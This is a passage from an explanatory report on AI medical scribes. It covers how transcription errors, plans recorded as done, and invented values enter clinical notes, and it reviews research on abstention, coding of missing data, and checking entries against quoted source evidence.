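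- A patient said they didn't see a larger circular rash, and the noisy transcript lost the "don't".
- Pain that had been intense for two hours became pain that had been intense for two days.
- A patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless could now manage three or four steps.
- A patient describing a sore ankle appeared to add "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug.

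Even with clean audio, 19 percent of consultations had at least one clinical term that the transcript wrongly negated or failed to negate. Jiang and colleagues had instructed the language model to support safety-critical statements, such as allergies, with exact quotations from the transcript, but this does not prevent errors when the transcript itself contains words that nobody said.

This is good evidence that transcription errors cause false entries, because the experiment changed nothing else. The size of the effect in a real clinic is less certain, since the noise was artificial and commercial scribes may use other speech recognisers. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites Koenecke and colleagues, who argue that transcription errors disproportionately affect people with speech or language disorders, psychiatric presentations or non-native accents.

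An error that follows an inaudible reply is harder to trace than one that follows a misheard reply. The speech recogniser may turn the noise into words, or it may leave a gap that the language model then fills. When one product in the census recorded an aspirin allergy after an inaudible reply, either stage could have supplied the word "aspirin", and the finished note doesn't show which.

### Plans and options become events

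In other cases, the transcript is accurate but the note records something that didn't happen. All three products in the census recorded planned investigations as already done, in 32 findings from 11 consultations. In another consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed. Another clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the current visit. Meijer and de Jong found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had talked about their cancer history.

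A conversation may take many turns to settle what a note records in one line. Whether something happened, might happen or was ruled out often depends on small words such as "if", "or" and "sorry, not that one". A summary that keeps "ECG" but drops "reception will ring to arrange it" presents a planned test as one already done. Losing such details would also explain the withdrawn thumb splint. But this only describes the error, and none of these studies tested why models make it.

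Commercial products certainly make this kind of mistake, but it is much harder to say how often. The strict reviewers in the census upheld only 25 of 552 candidate errors in which a plan or possibility had become definite. This was the lowest share of any category, perhaps because the firmness of a plan is often debatable.

### How often do models abstain?

Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *ClinTraceBench*. They used language models to turn de-identified hospital records into 385 synthetic conversations, each covering several visits by one patient. One of their nine tasks has 1,500 questions about laboratory results and medications that the conversation doesn't mention, such as the patient's potassium level on a particular date. The correct answer is always "insufficient information". The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model abstained.

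| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.5 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 89.5 | 69.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 92.6 | 74.7 |

With no patient record, three of the four models usually failed to abstain. Haiku's abstention rate of zero is probably too low, because the scoring program missed many wordy refusals by the Claude models. The models abstained much more often when they had some information about the patient, but every model abstained less with the full record than with the last visit alone.

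Part of the reason may be that a model with one visit has less material to answer from. On a separate task, where the full record contained the requested laboratory value, the models gave the right value 12 to 16 percent of the time when they saw only the last visit and 78 to 84 percent of the time when they saw the full record. The shorter record therefore made the models look more careful on unanswerable questions but much less useful on answerable ones. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on the unanswerable questions even though it would be useless as a scribe.

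The longer record also seems to encourage invention. Wang and colleagues examined 307 full-record responses that the scoring program had not counted as abstentions. About a third were wordy refusals. About 54 percent of the genuine errors gave a made-up value, and the researchers concluded that the main problem was plausible invention rather than confusion between visits. They did not establish what in the longer record prompted the invention. Perhaps a chart full of potassium results makes a model more likely to generate another one.

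Across the four models, the gap between the last visit and the full record was 16.1 percentage points under the original scoring program and 9.2 under one that accepted more ways of declining to answer. Even the smaller gap is large enough to matter for scribes that draw on the patient's chart. Meijer and de Jong found that more chart context improved their notes. More context may well improve notes overall while also making some unsupported entries more likely.

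More capable models also fail to abstain. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 medical exam questions. Afrasyab removed the patient description, added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question", and told the models that such an option might be correct. The models still chose a specific medical answer 10 to 20 percent of the time, despite a hint that a scribe's template may not offer.

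Afrasyab also deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the models acknowledged the gap. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the share of overconfident answers ranged from 6 percent for Opus 4.8 to 28 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5's rate was 14 percent when it judged itself, but 30 percent according to the judges from the three other companies. Two independent clinicians were mostly stricter than the four judging models. On a sample of 50 responses, the clinicians found 52 and 70 percent suitably cautious, compared with 66 to 84 percent for the models. These figures are only a rough guide because the deletions were crude and many of the shortened messages could still be answered.

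A model may also identify a gap and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the models abstained only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of the time, and a small open model had the lowest rate. After the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on questions of this kind, its reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8 percent of cases, but it abstained in only 63.6 percent.

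Gu and colleagues largely closed this gap by training models to decide first whether a question was answerable, and to stop if it was not. The trained models abstained almost every time they had detected missing information. A scribe could similarly check whether the consultation gives enough information to fill a field before drafting any text for it.

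## What should a field say when the fact is missing?

Suppose a scribe checks first and finds that the consultation doesn't settle whether the patient has any allergies. If it leaves the field empty, the next clinician has to guess why. Perhaps nobody asked, the patient didn't know, noise covered the reply, or the software lost a clear answer. In other fields, a blank could also mean that nobody took a measurement, such as blood pressure, or that the field doesn't apply, such as the date of last period for a male patient.

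The right response depends on why the fact is missing. If a question was never asked, the clinician can ask it, but there is little point in repeating one that the patient couldn't answer. An inaudible reply may be recoverable from the recording. A lost answer is the worst case, because a patient who has reported an allergy, for example, thinks the practice knows about it and has no reason to mention it again.

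Software sometimes loses answers. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues at Hippocratic AI (2026) describe the company's voice agents, which talk to patients by phone and fill in forms from the call. In the company's audits, about half a percent of calls had a form field that needed correcting. Speech recognition or application setup caused the error in 60 percent of those calls, and in some of these nobody had configured the form-filling at all.

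Record systems can also make fields left blank for different reasons look the same. Oracle's health record software has a code for "no known allergies", but it indicates "not asked" by returning nothing. If a scribe sends nothing because the reply was inaudible, the record will look as though nobody asked.

### Codes for a missing value

HL7 is an international organisation that maintains FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. Its *ValueSet data-absent-reason* lists 15 codes for why an expected value is missing. Here is how they fit the invented telephone call about chest discomfort.

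| Field | In the call | Code | Meaning of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status | Nobody mentions it | not-asked | The workflow didn't lead to the value being known |
| Chest examination | Impossible by telephone | not-performed | Nobody carried out the test or observation |
| ECG result | Reception still to arrange the test | temp-unknown | The value may become known later |
| Onset date | "Yesterday", but the call has no date | as-text | The content is in the written narrative |
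| Allergies | Clinician asks; reply inaudible | No exact match | |

The patient denied breathlessness, so that fact is known and is not in the table. For the ECG, "not-performed" would also be true on the day, but "temp-unknown" indicates that a result is expected.

For the allergy field, where the patient's reply was inaudible, the best available record is probably "unknown" with a written flag, "reply inaudible, ask again". "Unknown" is accurate, but on its own it doesn't show that the patient replied. The code "asked-unknown" probably doesn't fit, because HL7 defines it as a source who was asked and doesn't know, and this patient presumably did know. The code "error" is for a system or process failure, which could be stretched to cover a noisy line.

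"Not-asked", "asked-unknown", "temp-unknown" and "asked-declined" are all subtypes of "unknown", so a program that doesn't need the detail can treat them alike. The remaining codes cover values that privacy rules hide, fields that don't apply or that a system can't support, and numbers that a computer can't represent. If the software drops an answer without detecting the failure, none of them helps, and it will probably record "not-asked", which is false.

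A known absence needs different treatment because it is information. FHIR records it as a positive statement. For example, HL7's *Example AllergyIntolerance/nka (JSON)* uses the SNOMED CT code 716186003, "No Known Allergy". Even the people who write the standards have confused this with a missing answer. An example in the US version of the rules used the same code, with the status "unconfirmed", for a patient nobody had asked about allergies. A program that reads only the code would treat that patient as having no allergies. A change request, HL7's *Allergy Intolerance example for UNKNOWN allergy status does not use unknown*, led to a replacement code that means "Patient not asked".

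### Three values, and two ways to leave one out

A yes-or-no field forces a model to invent an answer when the source gives none. *Three-valued extraction* instead has the model report each finding as present (with its value, if it has one), explicitly absent, or unknown.

The file format matters too. In JSON, a field's name is called its key, and its value may be *null*. A scribe could therefore return any of three things for smoking:

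- `{"smoker": false}` asserts that the patient does not smoke.
- `{"smoker": null}` shows that the output includes the field but has no value for it.
- `{}` has no key for smoking at all. The model may have found nothing, or it may have skipped the field or run out of space.

Many programs treat a null field and an absent field the same way, so nobody can tell whether the model evaluated the field. Null also doesn't show why the value is missing. FHIR can record the reason in a companion entry. In the example in HL7's *Empty Sections and Missing Data*, a patient's record has no `birthDate` but has a `_birthDate` with the code "unknown".

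The US rules in HL7's *Must Support* require a system to leave an element out if the reason the data are missing is unknown, and to send the reason if it is known. A system that receives a record without the element must take the omission to mean that the sender doesn't have the data, not that the answer is "no".

Leaving keys out is often the practical choice. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, built a system that extracts nursing observations from transcripts into a schema with 193 fields. An average transcript contains about 13 observations, so an output that included every field would have about 180 nulls. Their prompt tells the model to omit any observation that the transcript doesn't support. The drawback is that an observation the system misses looks the same in the output as one the nurse never mentioned, and the best version of the system recovered only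 82 percent of the observations in the transcripts.

Three values may not be enough either, because the source may contain conflicting answers, as when a patient gives two different doses for the same drug. The form-filling system that Mukherjee and colleagues describe has a special symbol for an unfilled field, and it can separately mark a field as unresolved after comparing the candidate answers from the whole call.

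### What an invented value costs on a benchmark

Training can reward guessing when tests give no credit for a blank, so it matters how a test scores a value that a model invents for an empty field. In 2026, two companies each published a document extraction benchmark called ExtractBench. The benchmarks mostly use documents such as contracts, financial filings and tax forms, but an empty field poses the same problem there as in a medical note.

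*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a February benchmark from Contextual AI, distinguishes between a value, a null and a missing key. It defines an omission as leaving out the key when the right answer is a value, and a hallucination as supplying a value when the right answer is null. However, its headline result is a single pass rate, which doesn't show how many failures were of each kind.

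Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, the July benchmark from LlamaIndex, treat a missing key as if it were a null. Their score combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the expected answers that it returned. Every single-valued field counts towards both, even when the right answer is null. A correct null therefore earns credit, and an invented value lowers both precision and recall. (LlamaIndex's own extraction product came first in the results.)

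Of four fields from the telephone call, breathlessness should be recorded as denied, medication as paracetamol, and allergies and smoking as null. The fluent draft gets only breathlessness right, so it would score 25 percent under the July rules. A draft that asserts only what was said would score 100 percent. An entirely empty record would score 50 percent, because null is correct for two of the four fields.

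This removes the reward for guessing, because an invented value can never score higher than a null when the source has no answer. But a system that does very little can still score well. Under the same rules, an empty record in the nursing schema would score about 93 percent on an average transcript. The July rules also penalize inventing an allergy and leaving out a real one equally. Only the February labels would let a hospital see which error a product tends to make.

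One of the July scoring rules accepts either "false" or null for an unticked box on certain scanned forms. This is harmless on a drilling permit but would be dangerous in medicine, because an unticked box beside "penicillin allergy" on a health questionnaire could mean that the patient has no such allergy or that they never reached that page.

### Can a model tell "no" from "not documented"?

A schema with three values helps only if the model uses them consistently. Murin (2026) tested this in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, using hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified US records. The schema had 17 fields, such as kidney injury, cognitive impairment and financial hardship. For each field, the model had to answer "yes" if the summary recorded the finding as present, "no" if it explicitly recorded it as absent, and "not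 documented" if it didn't mention it.

Murin wrote three prompts for the same schema. One explained the task in prose, one told the model to quote the relevant passages before answering, and one asked a separate question for each field. He ran all three on the same 1,500 summaries with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and the larger GPT-5.4. He turned off random sampling, so any difference between the answers came from the wording of the prompt.

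He measured agreement between prompts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The median kappa was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. He also ran the small model on a larger set of 6,500 summaries, where he counted 24,523 disagreements and sorted them by type.

| Answers from two prompts | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
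| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

Different prompts rarely produced outright contradictory answers. Most disagreements were about whether something was denied in a summary or just not mentioned. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", median agreement rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. Merging any two categories tends to raise agreement, so the rise alone is weak evidence. The breakdown in the table is better evidence, because the disagreements could have fallen mostly between other categories.

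A larger model didn't solve the problem. Its answers agreed better across the three prompts on whether a finding was present, but slightly worse on whether the summary stated that it was absent or didn't mention it. The effect varied widely by field. Agreement rose by 0.42 for cognitive impairment and fell by 0.40 for acute kidney injury. Changing the model also altered the answers more than rewording the prompt did. With the prompt fixed, the median agreement between the two models was only 0.32 to 0.43. If a hospital's scribe vendor upgrades the model, many fields that used to be left blank might now state that a finding is absent, or the reverse, without any change to the template.

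This could mislead a reader, for example in the separate field for mental status. When the prompt asked a question for each field, the model recorded some patients as "intact" where the quote-first prompt had produced "not documented". Murin suggests that the question format led the model to treat a missing cognitive assessment as a sign of normal cognition.

The study measures consistency, not accuracy. Nobody read the summaries to establish the right answers, so two prompts could agree and both be wrong. Some summaries may also be ambiguous. A doctor who calls a recovery "uneventful" could be saying there was no kidney injury, or could just not be mentioning one. The results come from one hospital's discharge summaries and one company's models, and they may not apply to transcripts, where a patient's "no" usually follows a direct question.

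Murin suggests two remedies. The first is to merge "no" and "not documented", which gives steadier results and suits a researcher who only wants to find patients with a condition. It would not suit an allergy field, because a prescriber needs to know which of the two applies. The second remedy fits better there. It uses one field for whether the patient has an allergy and another for whether the source addresses allergies at all. Murin didn't test whether models answer these two questions more consistently than the combined one.

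### What happens when software treats missing as normal

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026), an emergency physician in Chile, measured the effect of ignoring the distinction when calculating risk scores, which add up points for a patient's findings and sort patients into risk bands. MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of how well language models calculate such scores, treats anything a note doesn't mention as absent or normal.

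The HEART score rates risk in patients with chest pain. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the history, the ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 is moderate and 7 or more is high.

Suppose the findings in the note add up to 2 points, but the note doesn't mention troponin. Troponin is worth 0 to 2 points, so the total is somewhere from 2 to 4. That range spans the low and moderate risk bands, so the software needs the troponin result to classify the patient. If it assumed a normal result, it would report a score of 2 and classify the patient as low risk, which would be wrong if the troponin was high enough to add 2 points. If the findings in the note added up to 0 points, the total would be at most 2. The patient would be low risk whatever the troponin result, so the software wouldn't need to ask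 for it.

If the known findings add up to *k* points and each unknown finding *i* is worth between *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ points, the total lies between *k* + Σ*a*ᵢ and *k* + Σ*b*ᵢ. If both ends of that range fall in the same band, the band is known. Otherwise, the software asks for one finding that could change the band and then recalculates. For example, with 1 point known and both the ECG and troponin missing, the range is 1 to 5. If the clinician replies that the ECG is normal, the range shrinks to 1 to 3, which falls in one band, so the software doesn't need to ask about troponin.

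The same sum gives five possible consecutive totals for the invented telephone call, because the ECG and troponin are both missing. No HEART band is that wide, so nobody could place the caller in a band until the patient had the tests, whatever the patient said about their age, history and risk factors.

Vera Zúñiga used a language model only to read the note. The model labelled each finding as present, absent or unknown and supplied a supporting quotation. Ordinary code changed the label to unknown if the quotation wasn't in the note, then calculated the possible scores and selected what to ask.

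To test this, he generated 1,200 synthetic emergency patients, 200 for each of six calculators. He hid each finding with 30 percent probability and selected the cases so that half of the notes didn't determine the patient's risk category. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 read them, and a program with access to all the facts played the clinician. The "noisy" version of this clinician couldn't answer 10 percent of the questions, answered 5 percent wrongly, and gave a quarter of its numbers as ranges. The table compares four approaches. *Under-triaged* patients are those the system put in too low a risk category.

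| Approach | Accuracy | Questions per case | Under-triaged | Accuracy, noisy clinician | Under-triaged, noisy clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything missing | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% | 87.0% | 0.3% |
| Let Claude Opus 5.5 decide what to ask | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% | 88.0% | 8.4% |

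Treating missing findings as normal led to under-triage of about one patient in twelve. In 40 percent of cases, it also gave an answer before the known facts were enough to determine one. Calculating which scores were still possible avoided nearly all of these problems and took about half as many questions as asking about every finding.

Accuracy alone can mislead as a measure of such systems. With the noisy clinician, treating missing facts as normal gave the highest accuracy, 88.0 percent, because the study counts an abstention as a wrong answer and a system that assumes normality rarely abstains. The careful systems abstained when the clinician couldn't supply the one fact that mattered. When they did answer, they were right about 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the system that assumed normality.

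For part of the analysis, Vera Zúñiga had the systems assign the highest-risk category still possible whenever they couldn't get an answer. With the noisy clinician, this put roughly one in ten patients in a higher-risk category than their true one. He calls this the safe direction, but a department would have to see those patients sooner than they needed.

Assuming that missing findings are normal does more harm as more findings are missing. In a further simulation with perfect reading of the notes, that approach was 96.4 percent accurate when 10 percent of the findings were missing, 89.9 percent when 30 percent were, and 82.4 percent when 50 percent were. The careful approach stayed above 99 percent throughout.

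The reading model's mistakes also mattered less when they left a finding "unknown". Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, missed 17 percent of the denials in the notes. But it labelled those findings unknown rather than present, so the software asked about them, and final accuracy was 99.8 percent. The software asked roughly a third more questions with Qwen than with Haiku. Haiku made the more dangerous mistake of labelling an unmentioned finding as absent, but only about once in 45 cases.

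That record is far better than Murin's results would suggest, probably partly because of the notes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote them under instructions to state every documented value exactly and leave out even indirect hints about the others, and real notes are less tidy. The notes may also have been easier for the reading model to interpret because it belongs to the same model family. A small comparison with notes by Qwen suggested an advantage of about 3 percentage points. The clinician was also simulated, so the study can't show whether a busy doctor would answer the questions. The differences in safety between the approaches are more likely to persist in practice than the near-perfect accuracy.

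Vera Zúñiga checked how often real text contains enough information to determine a patient's risk category. Only 52 percent of 584 published case reports did, and only 13 percent of those that used HEART. Assuming that missing findings were normal gave the right category for 69 percent of all the reports, but for only 22 percent of those that used HEART. Authors write case reports to describe unusual patients, not to support a risk score, so emergency notes may contain enough information more often.

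### Won't the note fill up with "not documented"?

A note that listed everything nobody mentioned would be unreadable. The nursing schema alone would add about 180 lines of "not documented". Clinicians already seem to want shorter AI drafts. Morse and colleagues found that their scribe's account of the patient's current complaint was on average 4 percent longer than the version clinicians submitted, and concluded that clinicians edited mainly for concision.

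But shortening a note can remove useful information. Morse and colleagues trained a small model on those edits, and it cut the text by 17 percent. The cuts included some pertinent negatives, which are denials that bear on the diagnosis, such as "no breathlessness" in a patient with chest pain. Without that line, a later reader can't tell whether anyone asked the patient about breathlessness.

To limit clutter, the standards require an explanation only where a gap is dangerous. In the International Patient Summary, a condensed record that travels with the patient, HL7 requires a reason if the section for allergies, problems or medications has no entries. A summary can omit optional sections that have no data. Medplum, a software company, likewise advises developers in its guide *Representing Allergies* to record "no known allergies" or "unknown" only when clinically relevant.

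A scribe could also store a status for all 193 fields in the data and show the clinician only the few that matter for this patient. Vera Zúñiga's rule for asking questions would work here too, so the note would show an unknown if the answer could change what somebody does next. In the telephone call, the clinician is recommending a painkiller, so the note should show that the allergy reply is missing. It should also show that nobody examined the patient, because a later reader might otherwise assume the chest was normal. The scribe can store the status of the patient's travel history without showing it.

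However, hidden codes are lost when a clinician pastes the text of an old note into a new one. The few gaps that could hurt the patient therefore need to appear in the text as well. This can take one line, such as "allergies: reply inaudible, ask again".

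## How is a statement tied to the words behind it, and how is that support checked?

A line such as "allergies: reply inaudible, ask again" is useful only if the software searched for the reply. To show that it did, the software can attach to each entry the words it relies on. A program, a second model or the clinician can then check the entry against those words. Current models are good at finding a relevant passage. Deciding whether the passage supports the entry is much harder, and clinicians often disagree about it too.

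### Quoting before, during or after writing

A system can gather its evidence before it writes the note. *ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) does this for Thai consultations. Its prompt has the model break the transcript into single facts and record a short supporting passage and a rating of clinical importance for each one. The model then writes the note from the transcript and this list. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method raised a completeness score by up to 10.3 points over a standard prompt. A judging model scored completeness by checking which facts from a reference list appeared in the note.

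ASCRIBE lets the model see the transcript while it writes, so the model can still add something that isn't on its list. A stricter version would give the model only the quotes at that point. That would make unsupported details less likely, but the note would lose every fact that the first step missed.

The model can also cite as it writes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this on 222 medical questions instead of consultations. They gave fourteen models the relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to follow each claim with a short quote copied word for word. Code checked that the quotes were genuine. A judging model then decided whether the quotes alone supported every point in the claim. The table shows the results for five of the fourteen models, as percentages of each model's claims.

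| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quotes fully support the claim | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately. Its quotes at least partly supported 97.7 percent of its claims, but fully supported little more than a third. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share with full support rose to 85.1 percent. So for almost half of its claims, the evidence was available but the model had quoted too little of it. The problem may well be worse in a consultation, which is less orderly than a written guideline and where the evidence for one line of a note can be spread over several turns.

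Other systems write first and look for evidence afterwards. *LCDS* (2025) describes one that drafts hospital discharge summaries. It splits the finished summary and the patient's records into sentences, and numbers every sentence in the records. GPT-4o then reads each summary sentence and returns only the numbers of the record sentences that support it. When a user clicks a summary sentence, the system highlights the supporting record sentences. Because GPT-4o returns numbers rather than quotations, it can't misquote the record, but it can still pick the wrong sentence.

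Searching for supporting passages after a note is written works on any note, including one that a clinician wrote. However, it can link an invented sentence to whichever passage is the closest match. To prevent this, a prompt in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) requires the "shortest exact substring" that documents the same event as the fact in question, and excludes passages about similar events.

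### A field that starts from a quote

For a single field, it makes sense to get the quote first, because ordinary code can then block an entry that has no genuine quote behind it. Such a field could work as follows:

1. The model reads the transcript, in which every turn has a number. It returns a status (present, explicitly absent or unknown), a value, the shortest exact quote that establishes the whole value, and the number of the turn.
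2. If the status is "unknown", the code stores no value and moves on to the next field.
3. Otherwise, the code looks for the quote in that turn, ignoring differences in capital letters, spacing and punctuation.
4. If the quote isn't there, the code deletes the value, changes the status to "unknown" and records that the quote check failed.
5. If the quote is there, the code stores it with the value, and the note can use the entry.

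For the onset of pain in the invented telephone call, the model might return this:

`{"status": "present", "value": "yesterday", "quote": "the pain began yesterday", "turn": 4}`

The quote has to cover the whole value. "Yesterday" alone would pass the check, but it wouldn't show a reader what began then. Step 4 records the reason to distinguish a failed check from a subject that nobody mentioned. After a failed check, the fact may well be in the transcript, and the clinician may want to look for it.

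Vera Zúñiga's triage software used the same fallback. This fallback can discard a correct value if the model tidies up a patient's stumbling sentence, because the quote then fails the match. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, only 69 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes passed a check that allowed for small differences in formatting. At that rate, the code would throw out almost a third of the quoted entries. Asking the model to try once more before falling back to "unknown" would probably recover some of them.

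The same check accepted quotes with an ellipsis in the middle. That is reasonable when quoting a guideline but risky when quoting a consultation, because the omitted words could include "don't". A scribe could require two separate quotes instead.

### What a genuine quote can't show

Here is how the check would treat five false entries for the telephone call. The last two rows add a detail to the story.

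| Proposed entry | Quote offered | Is the quote in the transcript? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | "I don't smoke" | No | Blocked: the field becomes "unknown" |
| ECG performed today | "ECG" | Yes | Passes, though reception has yet to arrange the test |
| Ibuprofen for pain | "ibuprofen for the pain" | Yes | Passes, though the clinician switched to paracetamol |
| No known allergies | "no allergies" | Yes, if the clinician asked "No allergies?" | Passes, though the patient's reply was inaudible |
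| Aspirin allergy | "aspirin" | Yes, if the speech recogniser turned the noise into that word | Passes, though nobody said it |

The check blocks the invention that has no supporting words in the source, and it is worth having because it takes almost no resources to run. The other four entries need different remedies.

The ECG entry fails because its quote, though real, doesn't support the claim. A second model that compares the two should detect that the word "ECG" doesn't establish that anyone performed one.

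That comparison wouldn't catch the ibuprofen entry, because the quote "ibuprofen for the pain" supports it. The clinician's correction comes in the next words, outside the quote. Zhang and colleagues gave the judging model only the question, the claim and its quotes, so it would have passed this entry. To catch a retraction, the judge needs the rest of the conversation, or at least every later mention of the same drug.

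For the allergy entry, the code could require the quote to come from one of the patient's turns. This works only if the software has labelled the speakers correctly. When a patient answers "no" to a question about breathlessness, the shortest exact quote is "no", which probably occurs many times in the call. The evidence span for a denial should therefore include the question as well as the answer.

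No check against the transcript can catch the aspirin entry, because the transcript itself is wrong. A scribe could transcribe the recording twice and flag passages that differ, though both transcriptions could contain the same mistake. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) didn't test such flagging, but they did transcribe recordings twice as a control in *AegisVox*, a study of how to disguise voices in medical recordings. GPT-5.4 extracted 25,778 clinical facts from transcripts of 390 simulated conversations, then found 96.97 percent of them intact in a second transcription of the same audio, made with the same speech recognition model and settings. Some of the other 780 may reflect GPT-5.4's inconsistency as a judge, not a change in the words. Having a person listen to the recording is more dependable than transcribing it twice.

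### Linked Evidence

Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, already lets clinicians trace a draft note to its source with a feature called Linked Evidence. According to the company's help page, when a clinician highlights any text in the draft, the software highlights the corresponding passage of the transcript. The clinician can then double-click the passage or press a button to hear the original audio. An Abridge promotional page says the links cover all the material the scribe receives, which can include data from the patient's earlier visits.

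The audio makes this more useful than a quote alone, because a clinician who hears noise where the transcript has "aspirin" can correct the note. This check is possible only while someone keeps the recording. The help page describes what the clinician sees and does, but not how the software chooses a passage or how often it chooses the right one. A highlighted passage may also be about the right subject without supporting the entry, as with the ECG. The clinician has to suspect an entry before highlighting it, so the feature helps more with checking doubtful entries than with finding them.

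### Checking one claim at a time

To find doubtful lines automatically, a system can split the note into separate claims and test each one against the source. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system of this kind at Stanford. It checks the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay, using the patient's other records as the source. Its steps are:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the summary as simple statements that each make one claim.
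2. The system breaks the patient's records into statements in the same way and stores them in a searchable database.
3. For each claim in the summary, the system retrieves the most relevant statements from the records, up to 50 of them, with their dates and the type of note they came from.
4. The language model compares the claim with these statements, labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", and gives a reason.

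VeriFact labels a claim "Not Supported" if the records contradict it or only partly support it, and "Not Addressed" if they don't mention the matter. In one example summary, doctors had intubated a patient (put in a breathing tube) because of worsening septic shock. The patient did have septic shock and was intubated, but the reason in the records was a medical procedure. VeriFact labelled the claim "Not Supported", whereas a search for matching words could easily have accepted it.

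The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 intensive care patients, some written by the original doctors and some by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each of more than 13,000 statements, and the majority view became the reference answer. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement, so hospitals can't have people check every note this way.

In the 2025 preprint, VeriFact agreed with the reference answers on up to 92.7 percent of statements from the model-written summaries. Fox and colleagues cite 93.2 percent agreement (95 percent confidence interval 92.3 to 94.0) for the best configuration in the later published version. The highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5 percent, and the preprint suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task.

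The comparison favors VeriFact in several ways. Its 92.7 percent is for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5 percent is for single claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8 percent. VeriFact was also compared with a majority view, which is more stable than the opinion of a single clinician, against which the clinicians were compared. The 92.7 percent also comes from the best of many configurations, of which the researchers' dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), lists 54.

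Most statements in the model-written summaries were true to the records, so high overall agreement largely reflects easy cases. Agreement was far lower, at 34 percent, on single claims in these summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported". That is close to the 33 percent that results when three people split two to one, because only one of the three pairs agrees. So when one clinician judged a claim unsupported, the other two typically didn't. An automatic checker can't be shown to be right about unsupported claims if the experts whose labels it is tested against disagree about them.

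VeriFact also had trouble distinguishing its two negative labels. It tended to choose "Not Supported" where the clinicians chose "Not Addressed", and merging the two labels raised agreement on the doctors' own summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. Murin found that models also had trouble separating "no" from "not documented".

Even after the merger, agreement on the doctors' summaries was only about 79 percent. The doctors knew things that weren't in the records available to VeriFact. A clinician who corrects a scribe's draft from memory will cause the same problem, because the checker will have no evidence for a true addition. VeriFact can also find support for a false statement, because it treats everything in the record as true, including old errors that were copied forward.

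Splitting a note into claims can introduce mistakes. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes. Checking whole sentences has drawbacks too, because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one, and a single label can't describe both.

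*Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) checks a note with questions instead of splitting it into statements. A model writes questions from the note, each with the answer "yes", and then answers them using only the source. "No" points to a contradiction and "I don't know" to an invention. In a test on news summaries, this caught 33 of 38 errors in which a summary included something that wasn't in the article. The researchers chose ten questions per document to balance stability and cost, but ten would leave much of a note unchecked if it were as long as those in the Tortus study.

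### Grading the support

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Abridge's white paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes five levels of support that the company uses to assess its notes. The examples below are from the telephone call.

| Level | Meaning | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript states it | No breathlessness |
| Reasonable inference | Most clinicians would confidently infer it | Clinician considered a heart problem (because they are arranging an ECG) |
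| Questionable inference | Plausible, but so are other readings | Clinician suspects a strained muscle (because they recommended a painkiller) |
| Unmentioned | The transcript gives no basis for it | Non-smoker |
| Contradiction | The transcript conflicts with it | ECG performed today |

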